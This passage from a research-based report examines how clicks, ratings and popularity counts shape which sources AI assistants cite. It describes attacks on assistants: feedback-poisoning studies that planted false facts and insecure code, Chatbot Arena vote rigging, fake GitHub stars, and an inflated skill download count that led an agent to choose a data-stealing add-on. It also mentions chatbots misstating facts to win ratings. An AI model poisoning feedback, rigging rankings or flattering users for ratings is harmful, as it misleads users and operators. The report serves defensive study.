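ChatGPT had the most concentrated citations and the fewest machine-written sources, and Copilot was the opposite. This may be chance, since there were only four assistants, but it is a reason not to treat concentration as a sign of low quality. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, and a third of those went to government sites. The same 25 websites supplied only 2.9% of the machine-written pages. Most of the rest came from sites that the assistants rarely cited, which suggests that machine-written pages were not being cited because their sites were well known. But a rarely cited site can still be popular with searchers, and the audit has no data on clicks.

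The true share may be higher than 16%, because the tool missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites known for publishing AI-written text, though it made no mistakes on 200 texts by people. Some of the machine-written pages were on government sites and may be accurate. The audit also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the share is rising. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2025) that suggests reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do. That would lower the quality of the pages available to an assistant before any ranking begins, regardless of user signals.

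Whether search systems prefer machine-written text depends on how developers trained them. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 meaning-based search systems on 14 collections, each with passages by people and machine-written versions of the same content. The five systems trained on examples that people had labelled as relevant to a query favoured the machine-written versions in nearly every test. The other eight, which were general-purpose systems or had been trained without such labels, showed no common pattern, and one usually favoured human writing.

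The researchers then used labelled examples to train three of the systems that had learned without labels. All three shifted towards machine-written text. On a scale from −1 (only machine-written passages at the top) to +1 (only human ones), one system moved from +0.28 to +0.01 on the main collection and another from +0.38 to −0.05. Huang and colleagues traced the shift to the labelled examples. The passages marked as relevant tended to have smoother, more predictable wording than the rest of the collection, so a system can learn to treat that style as a sign of relevance and favour machine-written text, which tends to share it. But the measured link between predictable wording and a passage's score was very weak, so other features of style probably contribute.

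This experiment is good evidence that training on relevance labels can cause the preference, but it isn't evidence of less accurate sources, because the two versions of each passage said the same thing. User signals could also contribute, since a system that learns from clicks could acquire the same preference if searchers click smoothly written results more often. That is an inference, because the labels in the experiment came from annotators.

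### Fewer clicks to learn from

The browsing study described earlier found that people rarely click the sources cited in an AI Overview. Grossman and colleagues (2026), cited in the study of Chinese platforms, found that about 51.5% of representative queries triggered an overview. Neither finding shows how many clicks the search engine lost, which would require comparing the same searches with and without an overview.

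Losing clicks could make rankings worse by making them more subject to chance, even if popularity never overrides quality. In the previous section's example, website A satisfies 60% of the people who examine it, and website B satisfies 50%. If 100 people examine each site, B gets more clicks than A, and so ranks first, about 7% of the time. If only 25 people examine each, that happens about 20% of the time.

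These errors are random, so they would add noise without steadily favouring worse sources. A lasting bias could arise if the people who still click are unusual, for instance because they distrust the AI's answer or want to read personal stories, and their clicks shape the rankings for everyone. But a search engine with less click data might also rely more on human raters or the text of the page, which would reduce the influence of users' behaviour. A decline in source quality alone therefore wouldn't show whether the ranking used too much click data or too little.

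### From user signals to worse sources

The claim that user signals cause source quality to collapse depends on several steps all being true. There is strong evidence for the early steps but little for the later ones.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour changes how a search system ranks pages | Shown | Court findings about Google; Microsoft's FLAIR |
| That ranking affects which pages an assistant reads | Shown for some assistants | Testimony about Copilot; Google's account of its AI search features |
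| Retrieval limits what the assistant cites | Shown for ChatGPT | Chen and Koudas |
| A displayed popularity figure changes which source a model sides with | Shown in the laboratory, inconsistently | Schuster and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |
| The pages that gain from user signals are less reliable than those they displace | Inferred | Users often can't judge accuracy |
| Cited sources have become less reliable over time | Not shown by these audits | One-off measurements, or no measure of reliability |
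| User signals caused the decline | Not shown | No comparison with an assistant that didn't learn from users |

Reddit Answers is more likely to retrieve posts and quote comments that Reddit's users have voted for, but it's unclear whether this makes its answers less reliable. Goyal and colleagues based each of their questions on a real Reddit post, so they knew of at least one relevant post that the assistant could find. In large communities, each doubling of that post's score was associated with about 16% higher odds that the assistant retrieved it. Among the comments that the assistant used, only 0.5% had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments. The researchers didn't check whether the comments were accurate. Voters may have downvoted bad advice, in which case using fewer low-scoring comments would have improved the answers.

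The same doubt applies to the open web. The community sites that raters in Search Arena slightly favoured may have suited many of their questions, and a health agency's guideline can be both popular and right. Without access to any company's systems, researchers could add website traffic data to the citations that Seo and colleagues scored and check whether popular sources are more or less suitable than obscure ones on the same subject.

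## Can someone manipulate an assistant through ratings and clicks?

Most people who click a search result or rate an answer don't care which sources an assistant prefers. The supplement company in the vitamin D example does care, because it would sell more tablets if assistants cited its blog instead of the health agency's guideline. It could try to fake any of the signals described so far:

| Signal | What a manipulator needs | What it takes | Who could notice |
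|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on search results | Accounts or people that look like ordinary searchers | A few clicks for a rare query, thousands for a common one | The search engine |
| Ratings of documents | An account on the system that learns from them | Sometimes a single rating | The operator, which can trace a ranking to past ratings |
| Ratings of whole answers | Ratings that end up in the training data | 200 ratings in one test of a small model | The developer, if it inspects the ratings |
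| Public counts | Accounts that can vote, or a flaw in the counter | Little enough that merchants sell stars in batches | The platform, and outsiders if its records are public |

The best-documented cases of manipulation involve public counts. The evidence on fake ratings comes mostly from simulations and small models. Fake clicks are hard to study because only search engine companies have the click logs.

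### Fake clicks on search results

A company can pay people or run software to search for a phrase and click its page. The number of fake clicks it needs depends on how many real clicks it has to beat. In the earlier example, 9,000 people who searched for "vitamin D winter dose" clicked the forum thread. If 1,000 clicked the company's blog and the engine ranked pages by total clicks, the company would need more than 8,000 fake clicks to pass the thread. For a rare question on which the thread had nine clicks and the blog had one, it would need only nine fake clicks.

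Correcting for position bias can make fake clicks more powerful. Suppose the engine has shown the guideline at rank 1 and the blog at rank 8 in 1,000 searches. The guideline got 240 clicks, each worth 1.25 because 80% of users look at rank 1, for a total of 300. The blog got 10 clicks, each worth 20 because only 5% of users look at rank 8, for a total of 200. Six fake clicks on the blog would raise its total to 320 and put it ahead. If the engine counted raw clicks, the company would need 231 fake clicks.

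A real search engine may limit such large weights, and it could also detect crude manipulation when the formula produces impossible estimates. With 50 fake clicks, for example, the formula would estimate that the blog appeals to 114% of the people who look at it.

Fake clicks that change a search engine's ranking could affect every assistant that uses that ranking, but not all assistants do. Nearly all the pages ChatGPT retrieved in Chen and Koudas's study were missing from Google's top 50 results, so fake clicks on Google might have little effect on ChatGPT.

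### Invalid traffic in the data Google must share

If the EU's data-sharing order takes effect, fake clicks on Google could also influence its rivals. The order therefore requires Google to remove "invalid traffic" from the shared data. PPC Land reports that this means queries, clicks and showings of results that don't come from real people or genuine interest, such as spam, fraud and machine-generated activity. Taken literally, the definition would cover a search that an AI agent runs for a real person.

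Google blocks some automated queries before it shows any results, so those never enter the data. But the dataset Google has offered rivals since 2024 includes, unmarked, clicks that its click-spam systems would flag. Under the new rule, Google must filter the data with the same methods it uses in its ordinary business, as far as this is technically possible and creates no extra cost from the sharing. On request, it must also explain how the filtering works and affects the data, without revealing business secrets.

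Google objected that it had invested heavily in its spam filters. It also said that regularly sharing filtered data would let recipients work out how to defeat its protections against scraping, the automated copying of its results. This concern about scraping is plausible, because a recipient could compare traffic it knew to be fake with what remained in the data. Limiting access to audited companies reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Google also argued that requiring it to explain its filters to recipients would give them the Commission's job of monitoring compliance.

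Other companies had the opposite worry, that Google could call useful data invalid and leave it out. The Commission responded by adding the requirement that Google use its own filtering methods. This gives rivals some protection, since Google has little reason to discard good data that it relies on itself. But rivals will find the filtering hard to check, because Google must remove account names, internet addresses, device identifiers and exact times under the privacy rules, and send the records in random order. Without those details, a rival can't easily tell whether 500 clicks came from 500 people or from one person with a script, so it has to rely on Google's filtering.

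The privacy rules also make manipulation harder for a company promoting a supplement with an invented name. Google can't release queries that contain rare words, so more than 50 accounts would have to search for that name before any of those queries reached one of Google's rivals.

### Fake ratings of documents

A workplace assistant is harder for outsiders to reach because they need an account. But if it works like Microsoft's FLAIR, a single negative vote can remove a document from the results. If the health insurer in the earlier example let customers rate answers, someone from the supplement company could become a customer and mark down answers that cited the guideline. The insurer could trace the guideline's disappearance to that rating, but only if somebody noticed it was missing.

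*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) examines this risk in coding assistants that learn from whether programmers accept, reject or correct their suggestions. It lists seven types of component that can learn from this feedback, including one that finds earlier examples for the model to read and one that ranks the model's suggestions. An attacker needs only ordinary accounts that have agreed to share feedback.

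The researchers built two test systems based on existing designs. One retrieved examples from past feedback, and the other kept training its model on feedback. In both, false feedback led the assistant to suggest harmful code to other users, and the defences they examined didn't solve the problem. The first system is fairly close to a retrieval-backed assistant, since what the model reads depends on earlier users. However, the attacker could choose the text that the model later read by submitting corrected code as feedback, which gives much more control than star ratings alone.

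### Fake ratings of answers

A user who rates whole answers can't write them or choose the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could still teach a model something false, in a series of experiments led from MIT and later revised. The simulated attacker got the model to state a false claim in some of its answers, then gave those answers a thumbs-up and the correct ones a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on a mix of this hostile feedback and ordinary feedback. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

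In the main experiment, 10% of 2,000 training examples were hostile. The false claims were about invented things, such as an animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests, and afterwards it did so in up to 65%. Each question had two options, so guessing would produce the false answer 50% of the time. The hostile ratings had therefore turned the model's strong preference for the correct answer into a modest preference for the false one.

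The results were very different when the model had to answer in its own words:

| What the attacker promoted | Hostile examples | Type of test | False or unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 65% |
| Invented facts | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open-ended | Mostly absent |
| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
| Invented facts, other training method | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 11% |
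| Invented facts, other training method | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |

Invented facts mostly did not appear in open-ended answers. Even when half of 10,000 examples were hostile, only 16% of these answers contained invented facts. People usually ask assistants open questions, so this result reflects the practical risk better than the multiple-choice one.

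The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model chose the false claim in only 11% of multiple-choice tests when trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to 65%. They also note that they couldn't test safeguards that commercial systems may have.

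The attack worked better on code. The attacker promoted a method of connecting to websites that skips a standard security check, and that method appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its knowledge.

This may matter for sources, although the experiments tested only claims and code. An assistant that searches the web already cites both guidelines and company blogs. Ratings that favoured blogs would only have to shift that balance, which is more like changing a coding habit than teaching the model about an invented animal. Song and colleagues trained source preferences into models, which makes such a shift plausible. But no experiment here tested whether hostile ratings change which sources a model cites.

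A developer running routine tests might not notice this kind of attack. The models' scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same after the hostile training. To find the problem, the developer would have to inspect the ratings or ask the model about the subject the attacker had chosen.

### Rigged votes on chatbot leaderboards

Manipulating votes on chatbot leaderboards is a less direct way to influence an assistant. The votes can affect which models companies promote, and researchers use them to study what people like in an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate attacks on Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names until a person votes, but the researchers could recognize a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They estimated that building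 the software to do this would cost about $440 and that, without defences, an attack would cost little more.

Raising a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 rigged votes. Because Chatbot Arena chooses the models for each comparison, the attacker would have had to start about 206,000 comparisons to cast those votes. If every comparison had to use a new prompt, the cost would rise to about $2.20 per comparison, or roughly $450,000 in total. The site already had bot detection and other protections, and its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings when the paper appeared in January 2025.

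A second simulation, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), found a more efficient way to promote a model. The site had more than 190 models, so only about 1% of comparisons would include the one an attacker wanted to promote. But the Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strengths of all models together, so votes between other models also affect its ranking. Suppose the attacker's model usually beats model A. A false vote for A over B makes A look stronger, and the attacker's model then looks stronger for having beaten A.

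Min and colleagues used every comparison in this way and improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved a model up one place, while vote rigging moved it up 15.

Both studies tried to change the ranking of models, not sources. Search Arena shows each answer's citations, so someone promoting a source there wouldn't need to identify the models. The supplement company could vote for any answer that linked to its blog. But few answers would link to it, so the company would have trouble casting enough votes to affect a reward model trained on them.

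### Bought stars and upvotes

GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source software, lets users give projects a star, and developers often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within short periods.

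The researchers found about 6 million suspected fake stars. After stricter checks, they identified 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to gain fake stars, with about 301,000 accounts taking part. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated. In July 2024, about one in six projects that received at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

Some of these projects may be innocent, because the method detects unusual patterns and can't prove that anyone bought stars. But it found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. About 90% of the projects it identified had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Many of the missing projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and He and colleagues infer that most were probably malware in disguise. Among the projects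 that remained, AI was the most common subject apart from spam and phishing.

Buying stars did little to attract real users. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, while a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with only 0.07% more. After two months, the association with fake stars became negative. These are correlations, and careless project owners may be more likely to buy stars and less likely to attract users. Only 78 of the projects with campaigns appeared in the available records of GitHub's Trending page, which suggests GitHub's ranking filtered out most of them.

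People can also look at a project's bug reports and discussions, which are harder to fake. A model that sees only the project's description and star count doesn't have that information. If stars sway models as follower counts did in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, inflated stars might influence a model more than they influence a careful developer.

The gain from fake votes may be modest on sites with many honest votes. Suppose one fake up-vote raised a Reddit post's final score by 25%, as it did for comments in the news-site experiment. If the link that Goyal and colleagues found between scores and retrieval were causal, the odds that Reddit Answers retrieved the post would rise by about 5%. A tenfold increase in the score would raise the odds by about 64%, enough to turn a 10% chance of retrieval into 15%.

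### Inflated downloads in a marketplace for AI agents

In 2026, researchers showed that fake popularity could lead both people and an AI agent to choose unsafe software. OpenClaw is an AI agent that can act on a user's computer, and ClawHub is a public marketplace for "skills", add-ons that help it with tasks such as managing a calendar. According to the ClawSouls blog, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an experiment in February in which he used bots to give a test skill more than 4,000 downloads. It became the most downloaded skill on ClawHub, and developers in seven countries ran it.

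*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a second case. Silverfort's researchers found a flaw that let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit. They published a skill for managing email and calendars that also sent them each user's name and network domain, then raised its count until it ranked first in its category. Over six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies.

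The researchers then asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose theirs and explained that this skill had the highest score, which depended partly on downloads. Silverfort reported the flaw on March 16, 2026, and OpenClaw's team fixed it in less than 24 hours.

The Silverfort case is direct evidence that a fake popularity signal can factor into an agent's decision. It is weaker evidence of how much the signal mattered, because Silverfort didn't report how often people or the agent chose the same skill when it had an accurate count. The company also used the case to promote its own security tool. Choosing a skill also differs from citing a web page because a skill runs on the user's computer, where it can do immediate harm.

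### Fake profiles in recommender systems

A recommender that looks for users with similar tastes is also vulnerable to what researchers call a shilling attack. The attacker creates accounts whose ratings resemble those of real users, and each account also gives a high rating to the item the attacker wants to promote. The system treats the fake accounts as people with similar tastes and recommends that item to real users.

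This attack depends on matching one user with another, so it applies less directly to an assistant that ranks pages by how well they fit a question. FLAIR compares questions instead of people, so an attacker would need ratings on questions similar to the ones other people ask.

Fake accounts are a common problem for any system that counts users. He and colleagues review research on social networks, which found that some sellers of fake likes and followers use bots, while others use realistic accounts or pay real people. Paid people are hard to detect because their clicks come from real devices. Their clicks would still be invalid under the EU's definition because the people clicking have no genuine interest, but Google would have to infer that lack of interest from their behaviour.

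### Do honest users dilute an attack?

An assistant may have millions of honest users, and their behaviour should outweigh a few fake ratings when many of them rate the same thing. Suppose 60% of 1,000 honest ratings of the vitamin D guideline are positive. An attacker would need more than 200 fake negative ratings to bring the positive share below 50%. If the guideline had only ten honest ratings, also 60% positive, three fake negative ratings would be enough.

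In the Chatbot Arena simulation, honest votes also made rankings harder to rig, though less than in proportion to their number. The fifth-ranked model had about 20 times as many existing votes as the lowest-ranked one, but moving it up four places took only about eight times as many rigged votes.

How easily someone can manipulate an assistant depends on how many people rate the same document or type the same query, not on how many use the assistant. Results for common queries, which make up most searches, are harder to manipulate because many honest users type them. Very few type the rare ones, which probably include many of the long queries that assistants write.

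A ranking model that learns from similar queries can partly protect rare queries from manipulation, because honest clicks on common questions about vitamin D also affect its results for unusual ones. But some designs limit how far honest users can outvote an attacker. FLAIR keeps only the latest few ratings of each document, so even 100 older honest ratings would have no effect.

In model training, dilution may protect even less. Hillel and colleagues tested it by promoting false financial news, such as a large fall in the stock market. The model chose the false news in 34% of multiple-choice tests with no hostile examples, and in 73% when they added 100 hostile examples to 10,000 ordinary ones. They conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share of the training data. They suggest this is because hostile examples all push the model in the same direction, while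 ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't push it back.

This result is a serious challenge to the dilution argument, but it comes from a two-option test on a small model that already often made mistakes about financial news. The ordinary examples came from a general collection of feedback, not from people correcting the same false news. If many honest users rated correct answers about the stock market, their ratings might counteract the attack. Honest ratings would offer less protection on an obscure subject nobody else asks about, or on medical questions where users can't recognize the right answer.

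A company can also train on only a small part of the feedback it receives. If it chose 1% of ratings at random, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 hostile ratings to get 100 into the training data. A large user base would then make the attack harder even if its success depends only on the number of hostile examples in training. But this protection would be weaker if the company selected ratings by topic and had few honest ones on the attacker's topic.

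### Planting text on web pages

The supplement company could also write forum posts that recommend its dose, without manipulating clicks or ratings. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) covers this kind of attack on AI agents that search many pages to write long reports. Planted text can work without any user signal if the search finds it and the model treats it as true.

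Planting text may be easier than faking popularity, since two posts take less work than thousands of clicks. In an experiment by Schuster and colleagues, two social media users who agreed were enough to outweigh a government source, although real web pages contain more competing information.

Anyone who opens the cited page can read a planted claim, but fake clicks leave no trace on the page. Deleting the post removes planted text from the web. A page promoted by fake clicks may be accurate, in which case only its ranking needs correcting.

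Manipulators can combine the methods, as in the ClawHub tests, which paired a deceptive skill with a false download count. A single written correction can also combine them. In a system like Mosaic AI's, which turns corrections into new documents, a false correction could add the supplement company's dose to the collection the assistant searches, unless a human reviewer caught it first.

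## What can keep popularity from overriding reliability?

Inverse propensity weighting corrects clicks for position, which removes one distortion, but the ranking is still based on what appeals to people. Developers have other options, each of which fixes a different weakness and has its own drawbacks. They can deliberately show lesser-known sources to some users, change how much each person's rating counts, judge reliability separately from appeal, or wait to ask for a rating until the user knows how the advice turned out.

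### Showing lesser-known sources at random

In the earlier two-source example, website A satisfied 60% of its readers and website B satisfied 50%. An assistant that read only the top source never discovered that A was better, because B started on top. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey and colleagues (2005) call this the entrenchment problem and argue for making search rankings partly random, so that some overlooked pages get a chance to be seen.

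Suppose the assistant bases a random 10% of its answers on A. Of 1,000 users, 100 get A and about 60 are satisfied, while 900 get B and about 450 are satisfied. Allowing for chance, A would have the higher satisfaction rate about 97% of the time. But this assumes everyone leaves a rating. If only 2.4% do, as in one of Microsoft's products, nearly 42,000 people would have to ask the question before A had 100 ratings. Random exposure is therefore much more useful for common questions than for rare ones.

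The users who receive the test source bear the cost. If A satisfied only 30% of readers, about 20 of those 100 users would get an unsatisfying answer who would have been happy with B. Bandit methods, named after slot machines, reduce this cost by testing a source less as evidence against it builds up. One standard version gives each source a score with a bonus for uncertainty:

score = average satisfaction + √(2 ln N / n)

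Here N is the total number of answers and n is the number based on this source. After the 1,000 answers above, B scores 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62 and A scores 0.6 + 0.37 = 0.97, so the next answer uses A. If A had satisfied only 30 of its 100 users, it would score 0.67 and still be used next, but it would fall behind B after about 35 more answers.

Random tests are harder to justify for medical or legal answers. The person who gets the test source doesn't know about the test, may not recognize a wrong dose or a missed filing deadline, and suffers any harm that results. These methods also learn from user satisfaction, so if users prefer the vitamin D forum thread to the health agency's guideline, a bandit will find the thread faster than an ordinary ranking would. A developer could restrict the tests to pages that have passed a reliability check, or have experts judge the accuracy of test answers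 before any user sees them, though expert review is slow and expensive.

### Limiting and weighting raters

FLAIR can rank a document with a single thumbs-up above one with nine thumbs-ups and one thumbs-down. Adding k imaginary neutral ratings to every document would fix this:

vote = Σ (similarity × rating) / (n + k)

With k = 5, the document with ten ratings scores 0.51 and the one with a single rating scores 0.13. A document whose only rating is negative would still have a vote below zero, so FLAIR would still remove it. To prevent that, the operator would have to require complaints from several people before removing anything, but an engineer who found a dangerous error in a guide would have to wait for colleagues to find it too. Limits on each person's weight do little against someone with many accounts.

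Another approach gives more weight to raters with a good track record. If raters make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, about 3.4 times the 0.41 given to one who is right 60% of the time. Someone who only guesses gets zero. To estimate p, the operator needs some questions with known answers, such as vitamin D questions that a doctor has checked.

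Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a different kind of track record. Its contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. According to *Community Notes* (2025), new contributors can write notes only after their ratings have helped five notes reach a status of "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) says that raters who marked a note as helpful may get negative feedback if the system later classifies the note as not helpful.

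Such a record shows how often a rater agreed with the final result, which other raters decided. A pharmacist who rejected a popular but wrong dose could have a worse record than people who accepted it. A manipulator could also build a good record on easy cases and then use it to promote a product.

### Agreement between groups that usually disagree

To decide which notes to publish, Community Notes looks for notes that people with different viewpoints rate as helpful. This is called bridging. Its core model predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

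predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the terms. The term μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the model infers from patterns in the ratings. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms, and it is the main basis for publication.

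The model's values are those that best fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for iᵤ and iₙ and 0.03 for fᵤ and fₙ. Because the penalty on viewpoint is smaller, the model attributes a note's support to viewpoint whenever it can. A note gets a high iₙ only if raters with different viewpoints support it. X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

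Suppose an assistant's operator used this model for sources on vitamin D. Of 100 raters, 90 distrust official advice (fᵤ = +1) and 10 trust it (fᵤ = −1). None is unusually lenient, and μ is 0.3. Ignoring the penalties, the model would give these results for the forum thread and a clinic's leaflet:

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
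| Forum thread | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clinic leaflet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

A ranking by average rating would treat the leaflet and the thread as equal, but only the leaflet passes the bridging test, and the size of the larger group doesn't help the thread.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since both groups could like a leaflet with the wrong dose. *Community Notes* cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X limits the model to one scale of viewpoints "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow. If that scale mostly reflects politics, a page could win support from left and right and still appeal only to supplement enthusiasts.

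Bridging is also slow. The penalty pulls iₙ towards zero until a note has enough ratings. If the pull is as strong as five extra ratings that each put iₙ at zero, a note whose ratings point to an iₙ of 0.6 would score 0.30 after five ratings and reach 0.40 only after ten. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the core model's other conditions. Of these, 178,783 (33.7%) had ratings that were favourable enough for publication, but too few of them. Such notes are published late or never. The paper proposes a rule that would publish more notes, and sooner, by checking each one against the notes X has already published.

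The delay is reasonable because a low bar would let through notes that had a few lucky ratings or support from a small coordinated group. X has added other defences against coordination. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) mentions a system that detects groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings.

Bridging would be harder to use in AI assistants than on X. Community Notes has about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and its model can infer raters' viewpoints because many people rate the same notes. An assistant's user usually rates an answer that nobody else has seen. The operator could combine ratings by source, since the same guideline appears in many answers, but it would then be inferring people's viewpoints from private conversations, some of them about their health.

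### A reliability score that can veto

Many ranking systems add up several scores, so high popularity can make up for low reliability. Suppose the forum thread scores 0.95 for relevance, partly because of its clicks, and 0.30 for reliability. The guideline scores 0.60 and 0.95. If relevance has 70% of the weight, the thread wins by 0.755 to 0.705. If the system instead excludes every page with a reliability score below 0.5, the guideline wins however many clicks the thread gets. This works only if the reliability score isn't learned from clicks.

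OpenAI already excludes some pages for reasons other than relevance. Its *Transparency & content moderation* states that ChatGPT may not link to certain websites with illegal, harmful or sensitive content, such as instructions for violence. These exclusions are for safety, but an operator could exclude inaccurate pages in the same way.

A veto can't stop the model from misreading an approved page. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5 often misread suitable sources. A veto may also leave the assistant with no acceptable page. The assistant should then tell the user that it found nothing reliable, but users may give that answer a thumbs-down, and training on those ratings could teach the model to answer anyway.

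The main objection to vetoes is that somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and experts have biases too. They may favour institutions they know, trust a famous site on subjects outside its expertise, or overlook good sources in other languages. Suppose there are 200 reliable pages about vitamin D, 160 from established institutions and 40 from new or minority sources. If an approved list includes 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, it contains 148 pages. The list would seem fairly complete, but new and minority sources would make up less than 3% of it, compared with 20% of all the reliable pages.

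Dropping the list wouldn't remove this serious problem, because ranking by popularity also shuts out new sources. A better list would distinguish sources that experts have judged unreliable from those they haven't examined. Experts could also review a random sample of the excluded pages. If 30 out of 100 were reliable, the operator would know the standard was too strict. Judging individual pages instead of whole websites would help a specialist's blog that gives the right dose, but it takes much more work.

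The objection is weaker for questions with a well-tested answer, such as the highest safe dose of a vitamin, and stronger for political questions or those on which specialists disagree. An operator could limit vetoes to subjects where experts largely agree and a wrong answer can do serious harm, and use ordinary ranking for the rest.

### Ratings after the outcome

Someone who rates an answer straight away is partly guessing how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) points out that this gives a chatbot an incentive to make users too optimistic. For example, a shopping assistant could earn a high rating by saying a product has a feature it lacks, because the customer rates the conversation before the product arrives.

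The paper proposes hindsight simulation. A real or simulated user acts on the advice, such as by buying the product, and a model simulates what happens next, including whether the product meets the user's needs. The evaluator, a person or another language model, gives the rating used for training only after seeing this outcome. The researchers fine-tuned several open-weight models as advisers with hindsight simulation and compared it with immediate feedback. In one version, the evaluator had complete information about the outcome.

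Simulation avoids the wait, but the simulated outcome has to be right. Whether a product has a certain feature is easy to check, but simulating the result of a vitamin D dose would require information about which dose is safe. A model that already had that information could use it to check the sources directly.

Real outcomes don't have this problem, but data on them is scarce and slow to arrive. Suppose an assistant asks people who rated its answer about their vitamin D levels three months later. If 2.4% of answers are rated and a tenth of the raters reply, 10,000 answers would produce 24 reports. Vitamin D levels also depend on diet and sunlight. If 80% of people who followed the guideline and 70% of those who followed the company blog had normal levels, the operator would need about 290 reports for each source to detect the difference reliably. That would take more than 240,000 answers,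 and the people who replied might not be typical.

Delayed ratings suit advice about purchases, travel and code, where people soon find out whether it worked. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a step toward using such ratings.

### An audit with user signals on and off

None of these remedies tells an operator whether user signals are harming its sources now. To find out, it could run the same questions through two versions of the assistant that are identical except that one ignores user signals. How to turn the signals off depends on how they reach the assistant:

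| Steering channel | How to turn it off | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in a table such as Navboost | Ignore the table when ranking | The search engine |
| Clicks in a trained ranking model such as RankEmbed | Train a second model without the click logs | The search engine |
| Ratings of documents | Set every vote to zero | The assistant's operator |
| Ratings of whole answers | Train a second version without users' ratings | The model's developer |
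| Popularity figures on pages | Delete them before the model reads the page | Anyone who can give the model documents |

The operator could, for example, ask both versions 500 questions, with five citations per answer. Both must use the same index and the same underlying model, apart from any retraining the test requires. The operator should also repeat the questions, because answers vary by chance. Experts then score the cited pages without seeing vote counts or knowing which version cited them.

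If 80% of the citations are the same in both versions, the experts need to score only the 500 that are unique to each version. Suppose 45% of the unique citations are unsuitable with user signals on and 25% with them off. Because unique citations make up a fifth of the total, this 20-point gap means that user signals increase the overall share of unsuitable sources by four percentage points. The experts should also score relevance, in case the more reliable sources answer the questions less well.

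This audit would measure the immediate effect of user signals but not a feedback loop that builds up over months. Even the version without user signals would search a web that earlier popularity had shaped. Measuring the long-term effect would take the year-long comparison of two copies described earlier.

The operator is in the best position to run the audit. Microsoft has tested FLAIR with and without ratings, which shows that such comparisons are practical, although its tests didn't score reliability. Outsiders could do the same with Community Notes, because X publishes the system's code and data. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* reports results from its own run of X's core scoring model.

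Outsiders can test a closed assistant by giving it pages with and without vote counts, or by comparing its citations with public measures of popularity. They can also look for technical clues. PPC Land's *ChatGPT configuration files reveal sophisticated search ranking mechanism* reports that ChatGPT's configuration files listed a reranker and a setting for how recent pages are. The reranker's parameters are secret, so the files don't show whether it learns from clicks. Only the company, or someone with legal power to demand access, could settle that.

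### What EU law requires operators to disclose

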